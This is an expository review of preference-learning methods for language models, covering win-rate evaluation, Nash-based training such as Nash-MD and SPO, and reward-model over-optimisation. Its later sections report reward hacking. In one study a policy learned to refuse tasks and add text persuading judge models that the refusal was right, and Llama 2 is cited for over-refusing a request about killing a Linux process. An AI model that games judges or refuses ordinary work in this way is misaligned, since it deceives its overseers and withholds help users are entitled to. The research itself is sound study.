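Zhang and Ranganath (2025) argue in *Preference learning made easy* that some form of win rate is the only way to evaluate a policy from preference data alone. Their proof relies on two conditions. For a single prompt x, response y and opposing response y′, the evaluation must increase with P(y ≻ y′ | x), the probability that y wins. For a mixture of prompts, policies or opponents, it must be the weighted average of its values for the parts. Every policy is a mixture of single responses, so the evaluation must be the average of h(P(y ≻ y′ | x)) for some increasing function h.

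This is the family of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues without the penalty. It includes the average score, because h can be the log-odds. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer the win rate to the average score, despite the paper's emphasis on win rate. It rules out some common measures, such as a policy's accuracy at ranking a fixed set of response pairs, since the policy may almost never produce those responses.

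Work on best-of-N sampling, where a developer samples N responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, has moved in the same direction. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) questions whether a true numerical reward exists, beyond the ranking it gives, if it can only be observed through comparisons. It judges a reward model by its errors in predicting wins instead of the squared error of its scores. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) treats the win rate against a chosen reference policy as the natural quantity to estimate and notes that this doesn't require the Bradley–Terry model.

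The weighted-average condition resembles the independence axiom applied to policies, and it is stronger than it looks. Someone who asks for a poem every morning might value a policy that varies its poems above any policy that always gives the same one, and a weighted average cannot express that preference. The function h also has to be the same for every prompt, so a question about an overdose counts no more than a question about spelling. Zhang and Ranganath could reasonably reply that they claim only to describe what preference data can support. A developer who accepts this reply may still conclude that the data are inadequate and start asking people how much each answer matters.

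Their framework is more useful for comparing training methods. If a method maximises a win rate directly, improving its objective always improves that win rate. DPO lacks this property because its loss can fall as the policy gets better at ranking the pairs in the dataset, even while the policy shifts probability towards bad responses that the dataset doesn't contain. Developers therefore have a reason to choose DPO checkpoints by win rate rather than by loss.

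Fine-tuning a model on the preferred responses has a different limit. Zhang and Ranganath prove that its win rate over the starting model can reach only

0.5 + 2 × the variance of the responses' average win rates

Suppose the starting model gives a good and a bad response equally often, and everyone prefers the good one. Their average win rates against the starting model are 0.75 and 0.25, with a variance of 0.0625, so fine-tuning reaches a win rate of 62.5 per cent. A policy that always gave the good response would reach 75 per cent.

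### Whether the choice mattered in training

Zhang and Ranganath also trained Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, with three choices of Ψ and four values of β. They used one judge model both to label all the comparisons and to measure the final win rates, so the training labels and the test reflected the same preferences. These are the win rates over the starting model when a Bradley–Terry reward model supplied the probabilities.

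| Dataset | Ψ | β = 0.001 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Log-odds (usual score) | 70.5% | 63.9% | 69.4% | 54.6% |
| Anthropic | Logarithm | 35.4% | 33.8% | 41.8% | 49.5% |
| Anthropic | Win rate | 65.7% | 64.6% | 69.9% | 51.7% |
| OpenAssistant | Log-odds (usual score) | 62.1% | 64.0% | 66.7% | 58.5% |
| OpenAssistant | Logarithm | 63.1% | 62.8% | 60.9% | 54.6% |
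| OpenAssistant | Win rate | 62.0% | 52.0% | 54.3% | 50.4% |

No choice of Ψ was consistently best. The logarithm did badly on the Anthropic data, unlike in the work of Wang and colleagues, who compared responses with a fixed and fairly strong reference instead of a random response from the starting model. Maximising the win rate, with the judge itself supplying the probabilities and β at its lowest, should in theory have been the best method. But on the Anthropic data it reached 65.3 per cent, less than the 70.5 per cent for the usual score with a learned reward model.

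Zhang and Ranganath conclude that how well a run optimises its objective matters more than which objective it uses. Across all their settings, runs with a lower training loss had higher win rates (p = 0.00008). Neither β nor the source of the probabilities had a significant effect, and no two choices of Ψ differed significantly. However, some of the correlation between loss and win rate is automatic, because the loss is partly a measure of the win rate. Losses for different Ψ also have different units, and the experiment covers only one small model and one training algorithm. The results still give some reason to doubt that changing the objective will help much by itself. Zhang and Ranganath suggest repeating a run with several random seeds.

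## Training by a game when no single score will do

A developer who maximises the win rate against a fixed opponent has to choose that opponent, and the choice can change which policy is best. The problem is worse when preferences form a cycle. With Ann, Ben and Cleo voting, response A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The best policy is to always give C against an opponent that always gives A, B against one that always gives C, and A against one that always gives B. Munos and colleagues therefore drop the fixed opponent and look for a policy that no opponent can beat.

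### A policy that never loses on average

Write P(π ≻ π′) for the probability that a response from policy π beats one from policy π′. The new objective is

max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

This describes a game. The first player picks a policy, the second picks whichever policy does best against it, and the first wants the highest win rate it can guarantee. If the first player always gives the same response, it can guarantee only 1/3 in the example, because some other response beats it two thirds of the time. If it gives A, B and C equally often, it can guarantee 1/2. Against an opponent that always gives A, for instance, its win rate is

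⅓ × ½ + ⅓ × ⅓ + ⅓ × ⅔ = ½

Some policy can guarantee at least 1/2, as long as players may choose at random among a finite set of responses. Call the first player's best guarantee v. The second player has the same options, so it can also guarantee itself v, which holds the first player to 1 − v. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that v equals the least the second player can hold the first to, so v = 1 − v = 1/2. A policy with this guarantee is a Nash policy. If both players use one, neither can gain by switching, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

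Social choice theorists have studied this idea since the 1960s as the maximal lottery, and researchers in learning from comparisons call it the von Neumann winner. *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) uses it to choose between AI agents instead of training one. For each prompt, the winners are the agents with positive probability in the equilibrium.

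If one response beats every other, the Nash policy always gives that response. With the three poems from earlier, it gives the rhyming one, whereas the Bradley–Terry fit ranks the unrhymed one first. The two methods can therefore give different results even when there is no cycle, which matters because cycles are rare with a capable judge.

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) cites a theorem that no other rule meets two consistency conditions. First, if two groups of people would each accept the same lottery, the combined group accepts it too. Second, if near-copies of a response are added, such as misspelt copies of a poem, they share that response's probability and leave the other responses' probabilities unchanged.

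Like the Borda count and the Copeland rule, the game takes no account of how much people gain or lose.

### Three types of people

Munos and colleagues use an example with three responses and three types of people to compare the Nash policy with the highest-scoring response. Type 1 prefers y₂ to y₁, type 2 prefers y₁ to y₃, and type 3 prefers y₃ to y₂. Everyone chooses at random between the other pairs. Type 1 makes up 1/3 − ε of the population, and the other two types make up 1/3 + ε/2 each. Then

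P(y₂ ≻ y₁) = 2/3 − ε/2

P(y₁ ≻ y₃) = 2/3 + ε/4

P(y₃ ≻ y₂) = 2/3 + ε/4

The first line, for example, adds all of type 1 to half of everyone else. When ε is zero, the majorities are the same size as those of Ann, Ben and Cleo.

When all pairs of responses are sampled equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their average win rate. The win rates of y₁ against the other two responses sum to 1 + 3ε/4, those of y₂ to 1 − 3ε/4, and those of y₃ to 1. The highest-scoring response is therefore y₁ if ε is slightly above zero and y₂ if it is slightly below. A very small change in the population can thus make a policy that maximises the score switch completely from one response to the other.

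In a cycle of three, the Nash policy gives each response a probability proportional to the winning margin between the other two. The margins above one half are 1/6 − ε/2, 1/6 + ε/4 and 1/6 + ε/4, which add up to 1/2. Doubling them gives the probabilities of y₁, y₂ and y₃:

(1/3 + ε/2, 1/3 + ε/2, 1/3 − ε)

When ε moves from 0.01 to −0.01, the probability of y₁ falls only from 33.8 to 32.8 per cent.

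The sudden switch happens only without a KL penalty. For small ε, the fitted scores are about ε, −ε and 0. With ε = 0.01, β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, standard training produces the three responses 37, 30 and 33 per cent of the time. These percentages also change smoothly with ε. With β = 0.001, it produces y₁ more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The example is therefore a stronger argument against weak penalties than against scores.

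Munos and colleagues believe that the mixture better reflects the diversity of people's preferences. It shares outcomes more equally than always giving the same response. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo each value their favourite response at 2, their second choice at 1 and their last at 0. If the policy always gives A, Ann gets 2, Cleo gets 1 and Ben gets 0. If it gives the three responses equally often, each person gets 1 on average. The average across people is 1 either way, but a personalised system could give everyone 2. Mixing is also hard to defend for legal or medical questions, where two people with the same problem should probably get the same advice.

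### Nash-MD step by step

Repeatedly training the best response to the current policy never settles on a Nash policy when preferences form a cycle. Training goes from A to C to B and back to A. An older method, fictitious play, trains the best response to the average of all past policies. That average converges to a Nash policy, but the developer has to store every past model.

Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, avoids both problems. (MD stands for mirror descent, a family of optimisation methods.) It works on a version of the game with a KL penalty for each player:

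P(π ≻ π′) − τ · KL( π ‖ π_ref ) + τ · KL( π′ ‖ π_ref )

Here τ plays the same role as β in the standard objective. This game has exactly one Nash policy, which is also the solution to the online IPO equation in the previous section. Each round of Nash-MD has three steps and uses a step size η that shrinks over time.

1. Build an opponent by mixing the current policy π_t with the reference policy: m(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ). This geometric mixture averages the logarithms of the two probabilities.
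2. Find each response's chance of beating that opponent, P(y ≻ m).
3. Start from the opponent and raise the probability of responses that do well against it: π_{t+1}(y) ∝ m(y) · exp( η · P(y ≻ m) ).

Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C 60, 20 and 20 per cent of the time, the preferences are those of Ann, Ben and Cleo, and τ is 0.1. In the first round the opponent is the reference policy. A beats it 50 per cent of the time, B 43 and C 57, so the update moves the policy to 55, 9 and 36 per cent. The second round gives 51, 10 and 38. Later rounds approach the Nash policy of the penalised game, which is about 47, 17 and 35. Without the penalty, the Nash policy would give each answer one third of the time.

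To show that the algorithm converges, Munos and colleagues prove that each round satisfies

KL( π* ‖ π_{t+1} ) ≤ (1 − ητ) · KL( π* ‖ π_t ) + 2η²

where π* is the Nash policy. Mixing in the reference policy shrinks the distance by a fraction ητ, and the finite step adds an error of at most 2η². The full calculation also contains a term for how well π* does against the opponent m. That term can only help, because π* never loses in the penalised game. With η = 2/(τ(t + 2)), the inequality leads to

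KL( π* ‖ π_T ) ≤ 8 / ( τ²(T + 1) )

after T rounds. The bound applies to the latest policy, so the developer doesn't have to store the earlier ones. It also doesn't depend on the number of possible responses, which for a language model is enormous.

The bound is a very loose guide to training time. With τ = 0.1, it guarantees a KL divergence of 0.01 only after 80,000 rounds. In the small example, the divergence is about 0.02 after two rounds, while the bound is 267. The proof also assumes that the developer can set the probability of each response separately and knows the exact win rates.

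### What remains of reinforcement learning

A developer can't list all the responses a language model might give, so Munos and colleagues use a policy gradient, a standard reinforcement learning method that samples responses and makes the better ones more likely. For each prompt x, they sample a response y from the policy and y′ from the opponent, then change the policy's parameters in the direction

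∇ log π(y | x) · [ P(y ≻ y′ | x) − ½ − τ log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

Apart from the penalty, this is the ordinary method with P − ½ as the reward. Subtracting ½ makes individual updates less noisy without changing their average direction. The developer also doesn't have to train a second network to predict the expected reward, which many reinforcement learning methods need to reduce this noise.

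However, the reward now depends on the opponent. In the cycle, C earns 2/3 − 1/2 when the opponent always gives A, and 1/3 − 1/2 when it always gives B. The Bellman equation still holds within a round, when the opponent is fixed, but values calculated in one round can be wrong in the next.

The proper measure of progress is how far a policy's win rate falls below one half against its strongest opponent. A developer can't measure progress by comparing each policy with the one before, because in the sequence A, C, B, A each new policy beats the previous one with two thirds of the votes, yet the last policy is the same as the first. With a language model, finding the strongest opponent requires another training run.

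A Markov decision process with a fixed reward always has an optimal policy that makes no random choices, but a preference game may have only random solutions. Without the KL penalty, the game may also have more than one solution.

### The summarisation experiment

Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts by playing against an opponent that mixed the model's own policy with the reference policy (the starting model). They varied the mixture from pure self-play to play against the reference policy alone, where the model learns the best response to that policy. They also trained a model by ordinary RLHF and used PaLM 2 Large to judge the summaries.

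| Share of reference policy in the opponent | Win rate over RLHF model | Win rate over starting model |
|---|---|---|
| None (self-play) | 48.9% | 98.3% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% | 98.2% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% | 98.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% | 98.7% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% | 98.5% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% | 98.2% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% | 96.5% |
| All (best response) | 14.8% | 94.3% |

The RLHF model beat the starting model 99.0 per cent of the time. The best Nash-MD model beat the RLHF model 59.8 per cent of the time, but Munos and colleagues warn against treating this as evidence that one method is better. The game-based runs used a pairwise preference model and the RLHF run used a reward model, so the result depends on how good each learned model was. They also didn't tune the settings of each method.

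These results also call for caution because the 59.8 per cent is the highest of twelve game-based variants, counting four that used averages of past parameters, and only five of the twelve beat the RLHF model. The drop to 51.9 per cent and the rise to 56.1 suggest that results can differ by several points between runs by chance. The model in the last row was trained specifically to beat the starting model, yet it did so less often than any other model in the table, so something other than the choice of objective must have affected the results.

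### One policy on both sides

Solving a game usually takes two learners, which for language models means training two large networks. In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) prove that one learner is enough. If both players start with the same policy and follow the same learning rule, the symmetry of the game gives them identical updates, so their policies stay the same and only one needs to be trained.

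Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO) samples several attempts at a task from the current policy, compares them, and gives each attempt a reward equal to the share of comparisons it wins. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then use that reward. For tasks with many steps, SPO divides the reward equally among the steps, which doesn't change which policies are best.

The researchers tested SPO on small choice problems and simulated robots. The baseline was a reward model that they updated throughout training, a stronger competitor than the usual pipeline. When three groups with different rankings produced a cycle, SPO came very close to the Nash policy, while the reward-based policy usually ended up giving a single response. When a true reward determined every comparison, SPO matched or beat the baseline. When the researchers flipped some answers at random, SPO did about as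 well as the baseline on some tasks and noticeably worse on others, probably because a reward model averages out errors and SPO doesn't use one.

In another test, the robot had to earn a high reward for the first three quarters of an episode and a low reward after that. SPO managed this, while the reward-based method often did poorly. But the reward model took only the current step as input, so it couldn't represent the goal. Adding the time and the reward so far to the state might have fixed this without a game.

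SPO's guarantee covers the average of all the policies from a training run. In one robot test, the researchers arranged the preferences in a circle, so that stopping in any direction from the centre lost to stopping slightly further round. During training, the robot's stopping point moved round the full circle. The average policy covers every direction, as the Nash policy should, but a developer who keeps only the latest model may get a robot that mostly stops in one direction.

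### The case that preferences add little difficulty

Wang, Liu and Jin argue that learning from preferences may be no harder than ordinary reinforcement learning, because existing algorithms can solve most of the problem. They treat preferences that come from a true reward separately from all others.

If there is a true reward, a program can use people's comparisons to supply rewards to an ordinary learning algorithm. It keeps a list of all the reward functions that fit people's answers so far. When the algorithm requests the reward for a new attempt, the program checks whether these functions roughly agree on how that attempt compares with one fixed baseline attempt. If they do, it returns the agreed value without asking anyone. If they don't, it has people compare the attempt with the baseline several times, converts the votes into a reward, and removes the functions that no longer fit.

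The algorithm needs no more practice than it would with a real reward, and the number of questions people must answer doesn't grow with the length of training. But the developer has to know the link function. Suppose outcome 1 beats outcome 2 in 70 per cent of votes, 2 beats 3 in 80 per cent, and 1 beats 3 in 90.3 per cent. The logistic curve fits these votes with rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386. A curve with a bend in it fits them with 0.2, 0 and −0.3. A gamble with a 61 per cent chance of outcome 1 and a 39 per cent chance of outcome 3 is worth −0.02 on the first set of rewards and +0.005 on the second. (The paper gives the two chances the other way round, which doesn't produce the reversal it describes.) Since outcome 2 is worth 0 on both, it is better than the gamble under the logistic curve but worse under the other.

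Long tasks add a further difficulty because their large reward gaps fall on the flat part of the logistic curve. The curve's slope is 0.25 at a gap of zero and about 0.00005 at a gap of 10, and the bound on the number of questions grows with the inverse square of the smallest slope. Wang, Liu and Jin suspect that a better analysis could avoid this.

When preferences don't come from a true reward, training can be set up as a game in which two players act in independent copies of the same task. Only the comparison at the end links the copies, and a Nash equilibrium of the game is a von Neumann winner. If people judge only the final state, such as how clean a kitchen is, each player can run a known algorithm for tasks whose rewards an adversary may change in every episode. The winner of the comparison receives 1 and the loser 0. If people judge the whole attempt, a different existing algorithm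 works under stronger conditions.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks preferences require an entirely new theory, but it doesn't defend the standard pipeline, since it handles general preferences with algorithms for games or changing rewards. Wang, Liu and Jin leave open whether an ordinary single-player problem would be enough. SPO doesn't settle the question, because its single learner's reward still changes with the policy.

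The same approach extends to conversations in which people compare whole exchanges instead of single replies. Shani and colleagues developed a self-play algorithm for this setting and proved that it reaches the Nash policy of the penalised game. According to Munos and colleagues, the algorithm's guaranteed speed of convergence depends on the smallest probability that the reference policy gives to any response. This probability is tiny for a language model, so the guarantee is weak.

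### When self-play settles down

Researchers have since looked for guarantees that hold without a KL penalty or with a real neural network. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove one for an algorithm called optimistic multiplicative weights update in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*. After an initial period, the latest policy approaches a Nash policy of the unpenalised game, and the remaining gap shrinks by a constant factor in each round.

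Their proof requires a Nash policy that gives every response a positive probability. The cycle of A, B and C has one. If the developer adds a response that loses to all three, every Nash policy gives it zero probability, so the condition fails. Nearly all the text a language model could produce consists of responses like this.

In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) analyse policies that share parameters, as neural networks do. They show that online IPO is the same as a simple policy gradient in which the policy plays against itself. Their proof that it converges needs a sufficiently strong KL penalty, because the opponent changes with every update and, if the penalty is weak, the policy may keep adjusting to it without converging. They don't know whether convergence itself requires a strong penalty or only their proof does, but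 in their small experiments the policies didn't improve steadily when the penalty was weak.

A second KL penalty, for moving away from a recent version of the policy, removes the requirement. It makes each stage of training a more stable game, and the developer updates the recent version between stages. The practical algorithm, Nash Prox, uses a running average of past parameters as the recent version.

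### Games that penalise bad match-ups

A win rate is an average, so it can hide large differences between match-ups. Suppose response X beats every opposing response 60 per cent of the time, while response Y always beats half of them and beats the other half only 20 per cent of the time. Both have a win rate of 60 per cent. In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) replace the average with a measure of risk. One cautious measure averages only the worst half of each response's match-ups, which gives X 60 per cent and Y 20 per cent.

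Horwitz and colleagues prove that one policy can still play both sides under the cautious measure, even though self-play normally relies on the players' results adding up to 1 and here they don't. An opponent facing Y, for example, wins none of its match-ups in one half and 80 per cent in the other, so its cautious value is 0, and its value and Y's add up to 0.2. One policy is enough because adding a constant to every outcome changes the measure by the same constant. The two players therefore face the same problem apart from a constant, and they end up with the same policy.

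They report better results on safety with no statistically significant drop in win rate. The main version of their method guards against bad match-ups with an opponent's responses, not against bad results for particular users. A chatbot could win a majority vote against every alternative response and still fail the students who need the grant. The framework can also apply the risk measure across annotators, which addresses that problem more directly if the data record who gave each answer.

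### Do the gains come from the game?

Tiapkin and colleagues compared two game-based methods, Nash Prox and Online IPO, with Online DPO. All three sample from the current policy, but Online DPO assumes the Bradley–Terry model. They used each method to train Gemma-3-4B, an open Google model with 4 billion parameters, and had a larger Gemma model judge the results. Nash Prox beat Online DPO 53.4 per cent of the time, while Online IPO, which aims for the same kind of Nash policy, beat it 47.2 per cent. Both differences are statistically significant.

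Playing a game was therefore not enough to outperform a method that assumes a score. Nash Prox's advantage over online IPO probably comes from its second penalty, which is the main difference between the two. The researchers estimated that Nash-MD would take about 1,000 GPU hours per configuration, largely because sampling from the geometric mixture is slow, so they left it out of this comparison.

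In *Towards General Preference Alignment*, Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) obtained similar results for image generators. Their method, Diff.-NPO, also penalises the model for moving away from both the reference policy and its own previous version. On one set of prompts, the image model SDXL trained with Diff.-NPO beat the original an average of 77.0 per cent of the time across five automatic scorers, compared with 72.0 per cent when trained with Online DPO. On CLIP, the scorer that checks whether an image matches its prompt, Diff.-NPO did slightly worse than Online DPO for all three sets of prompts.

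Cycles can't explain these gains. To label the training data, Hu and colleagues generated eight images per prompt, ranked them with the same five scorers, and took the images with the best and worst average rank. Average ranks put the eight images in a single order, so the labels for a prompt contain no cycles. Hu and colleagues also varied the balance between the two penalties on a smaller model, Stable Diffusion 1.5. Penalising only distance from the reference policy turns the method into Online DPO, and a roughly equal balance worked best overall.

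In both experiments, the clearest improvement came from penalizing the policy for moving far from its recent versions. Developers can add that penalty to reward-based training without a game. The game itself has a well-supported advantage on artificial problems with strong cycles, which are designed so that score-based methods fail. For language models, that advantage remains unproven, and the small gains so far don't clearly justify the computation needed to generate and compare at least two responses for every prompt. A fairer test would train a score-based policy and a Nash policy from the same pairwise preference model, with equal tuning, on prompts where people's votes are known to violate the Bradley–Terry model.

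## Optimising against a learned model and recognising when to stop

A thermostat that earns more reward always keeps the room more comfortable, but a chatbot that earns a higher learned score may only have found answers that the reward model overrates. Developers fit the reward model to one set of responses. Training then moves the policy towards whatever scores highest, including responses that were rare or missing in that set, for which the scores are largely guesses.

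Unlimited comparisons of every possible response would remove this estimation error, but not the errors of form and scale. A single score still couldn't reproduce a cycle of preferences, and an overdose that most labellers miss would still produce only a small gap in scores. A pairwise preference model can represent the cycle, but its predictions for responses unlike its training data are also guesses.

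### A small error in the wrong place

Suppose a chatbot cites an invented study in one response out of 1,000. Those responses have a true value of −1, and ordinary responses have a value close to 0. The reward model scores the ordinary responses correctly, but its training data contained almost no invented studies, and it gives the responses that cite them +1. Its average squared error is only 0.001 × 2² = 0.004 and it ranks 99.8 per cent of random pairs correctly, but a policy that maximises its score cites an invented study every time.

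Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved in 2024 that for any fixed error on the training data above zero, however low, some distribution of that data allows high regret, meaning a policy far worse than the best one. If invented studies were ten times rarer, for example, the error would be ten times smaller and the final policy would be just as bad. They also proved that if the data distribution stays the same and gives every outcome some probability, a low enough error guarantees low regret. In the example, an error below 0.001 would mean that invented studies score below 0, so the policy would avoid them. This guarantee is little help for language models, because almost every possible response has a minuscule probability.

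A KL penalty helps only if it is strong enough. With β = 1, the best policy in the example cites an invented study 0.3 per cent of the time, and with β = 0.1 it does so 96 per cent of the time.

### The gold-model experiments

Measuring over-optimisation with human labellers would be expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model of 6 billion parameters instead, which they called the gold model. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 pairs of responses labelled by the gold model, optimised policies against the smaller models, and tracked the gold model's scores for the results. The gold model gives each response a single score and labels the higher-scoring response in a pair as the better one, so its labels contain no cycles or disagreements. Any shortfall in the gold score therefore comes from the smaller model's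 errors.

The gold score rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the curves:

Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly the errors offset them (this β is not the weight of the KL penalty). The researchers chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000.

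We can illustrate how to read such a curve by using the made-up values α = 0.6 and β = 0.2 in the formula for reinforcement learning.

| KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 3.0 | 1.14 |
| 27 | 5.2 | 1.41 |
| 55 | 7.4 | 1.48 |
| 109 | 10.4 | 1.37 |
| 403 | 20.1 | 0.00 |

The peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), which is 7.4 here. At a KL divergence of 9, the policy has about three quarters of the peak gain. Whatever the values of α and β, stopping at half the peak's KL divergence keeps 95 per cent of the peak gain, and stopping at twice the peak's divergence keeps 92 per cent. At about 7.4 times the peak's divergence, no gain remains. If the formula holds, a developer doesn't need to find the peak exactly.

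Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their curves peaked higher. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

One riddle from the experiments is "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows which answer the small reward model picked as the number of samples grew.

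| Samples | Chosen answer | Learned score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A description of a borehole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A description of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The sponge is the right answer, but the gold model rates the pothole higher, so the gold score is only a stand-in for quality. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any difference between the labels and what people want.

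Random errors alone need not make quality fall. Suppose the score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed and measured from their averages. Then, among responses with a given score,

average quality = score × Var(quality) / [ Var(quality) + Var(noise) ]

If the two variances are equal, a response that scores 2 above average is really 1 better on average, so a higher score still means a better response. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to responses outside the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped being useful. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly splits a judge's score into true quality, bias and noise. It counts a run as reward hacking, another name for this kind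 of exploitation, when training raises the bias while true quality stalls or falls.

### How far a given number of comparisons can go

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the gain from M comparisons when the KL divergence may not exceed K:

gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality across responses, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The formula uses the fact that the best of N random draws from a normal distribution is about σ√(2 log N) above the average. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant. A policy with a KL limit of K can do roughly as well as picking the best of e^K responses. The smaller of 2pM and e^K limits the achievable quality, so ten times as many comparisons justify only log 10,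 or about 2.3, more units of KL divergence.

The tests of the formula used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, the peak gold score followed √(log M) very closely (R² = 0.992), but log M fitted almost as well (0.990). Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. The tests selected or reweighted sampled responses instead of training a policy by reinforcement learning. The theory also treats the qualities of different responses as independent, so a comparison gives no information about similar responses, whereas a real reward model generalises to them.

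The formula gives an upper limit on the policy's quality but does not describe how quality falls under over-optimisation. To show that a policy can get close to this limit, Aouad and colleagues use an ideal reward model that scores each response at its expected quality given the comparisons. A response gets an average score if the comparisons provide no information about it. With such a model, the policy's expected score equals its expected quality, so further optimisation does no harm on average. Real reward models can be over-optimised because they give some unfamiliar responses higher scores than the data justify. One remedy is to score uncertain responses pessimistically. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 proof that this can work where training on the best-fitting scores fails, provided that the data cover the relevant responses.

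### Why accuracy on held-out pairs is a poor guide

Developers usually check a reward model by measuring how often it picks the preferred response in pairs they kept out of training. In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra (2023) describe a wider problem they call objective mismatch. Developers train the reward model to predict comparisons and the policy to get a high score, then evaluate the result on something else, such as benchmarks or users' opinions. They tend to assume that progress on one of these objectives carries over to the others. As an example of the problem, Lambert and Calandra mention that Llama 2's chat model refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which means closing a program. DPO merges the two training steps, but the evaluation remains separate.

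One reason for the mismatch is that the held-out pairs often contain responses the policy would never give. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trained five reward models, varying the share of training prompts paired with the policy's own responses rather than responses from UltraFeedback. They also built a sixth model that ranked everything correctly but gave most responses similar scores.

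| Prompts with the policy's own responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback | Variance of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.616 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.438 |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| Perfect ranking, similar scores | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

Of the five trained models, the one most accurate on UltraFeedback was the least accurate on the policy's own responses. Models like this tended to cause reward hacking.

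The last column matters because policy-gradient training depends on the distance between scores, which accuracy doesn't measure. If a policy gives two responses equally often, a score gap of 0.01 changes the odds between them 100 times more slowly than a gap of 1. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance of the scores raised to the power −1/3. Even a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore make training extremely slow if its scores vary little. Best-of-n sampling isn't affected, because it uses only the ranking.

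In their experiment, training against the perfectly accurate model with similar scores improved the true reward more slowly than training against less accurate models. After one pass over the prompts, the improvement correlated at 0.83 with the variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and overall accuracy correlated more strongly than either, at 0.94. These figures come from only a few reward models, including one that the researchers designed to make their point.

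In the first two passes, training on some reward models even worked better than training on the true reward, because their scores were more spread out. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. The best reward model also varied between policies, so a single leaderboard of reward models can mislead.

Average accuracy can also hide the errors that matter most. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that performance depends on how accurate the reward model is among the best responses, since training concentrates on those. A model that separates good answers from terrible ones can have high average accuracy and still fail to rank two good ones correctly.

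### Judges and pairwise models

Replacing the reward model with a language model that judges responses doesn't avoid the problem. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the gold-model experiment with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its scores and then trained policies against those judges. Some of the smaller judges scored responses immediately, while others reasoned first. The table's agreement statistic is 100 when two judges always agree.

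| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policy's final gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with written criteria | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning learned by trial and error | 85.1 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning copied from gold judge | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning copied from gold judge | 89.3 | High |

The second and last judges agreed with the gold judge almost equally often, but training against them had opposite results. Larger judges without reasoning only delayed the decline, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it.

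The high gold scores were also misleading. When the researchers read the responses of one high-scoring policy, based on Llama-3.1-8B, they found that it had learned to refuse the task and add text that persuaded judges the refusal was right. This tactic fooled the gold judge even after the researchers rewrote the judge's instructions to prevent it. It also fooled GPT-4.1, the judge for the Arena-Hard benchmark. This small model scored 89.6 per cent on the benchmark's creative writing tasks, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2 per cent.

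Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with pairwise judges, which rewarded each response by its share of wins against other responses to the same prompt. The judge without reasoning agreed with the gold judge on 90.0 per cent of pairs, but the policy still hacked it severely. The reasoning judge agreed on 94.8 per cent, and its policy again learned to manipulate judges. Training with a pairwise judge also took about six times as long.

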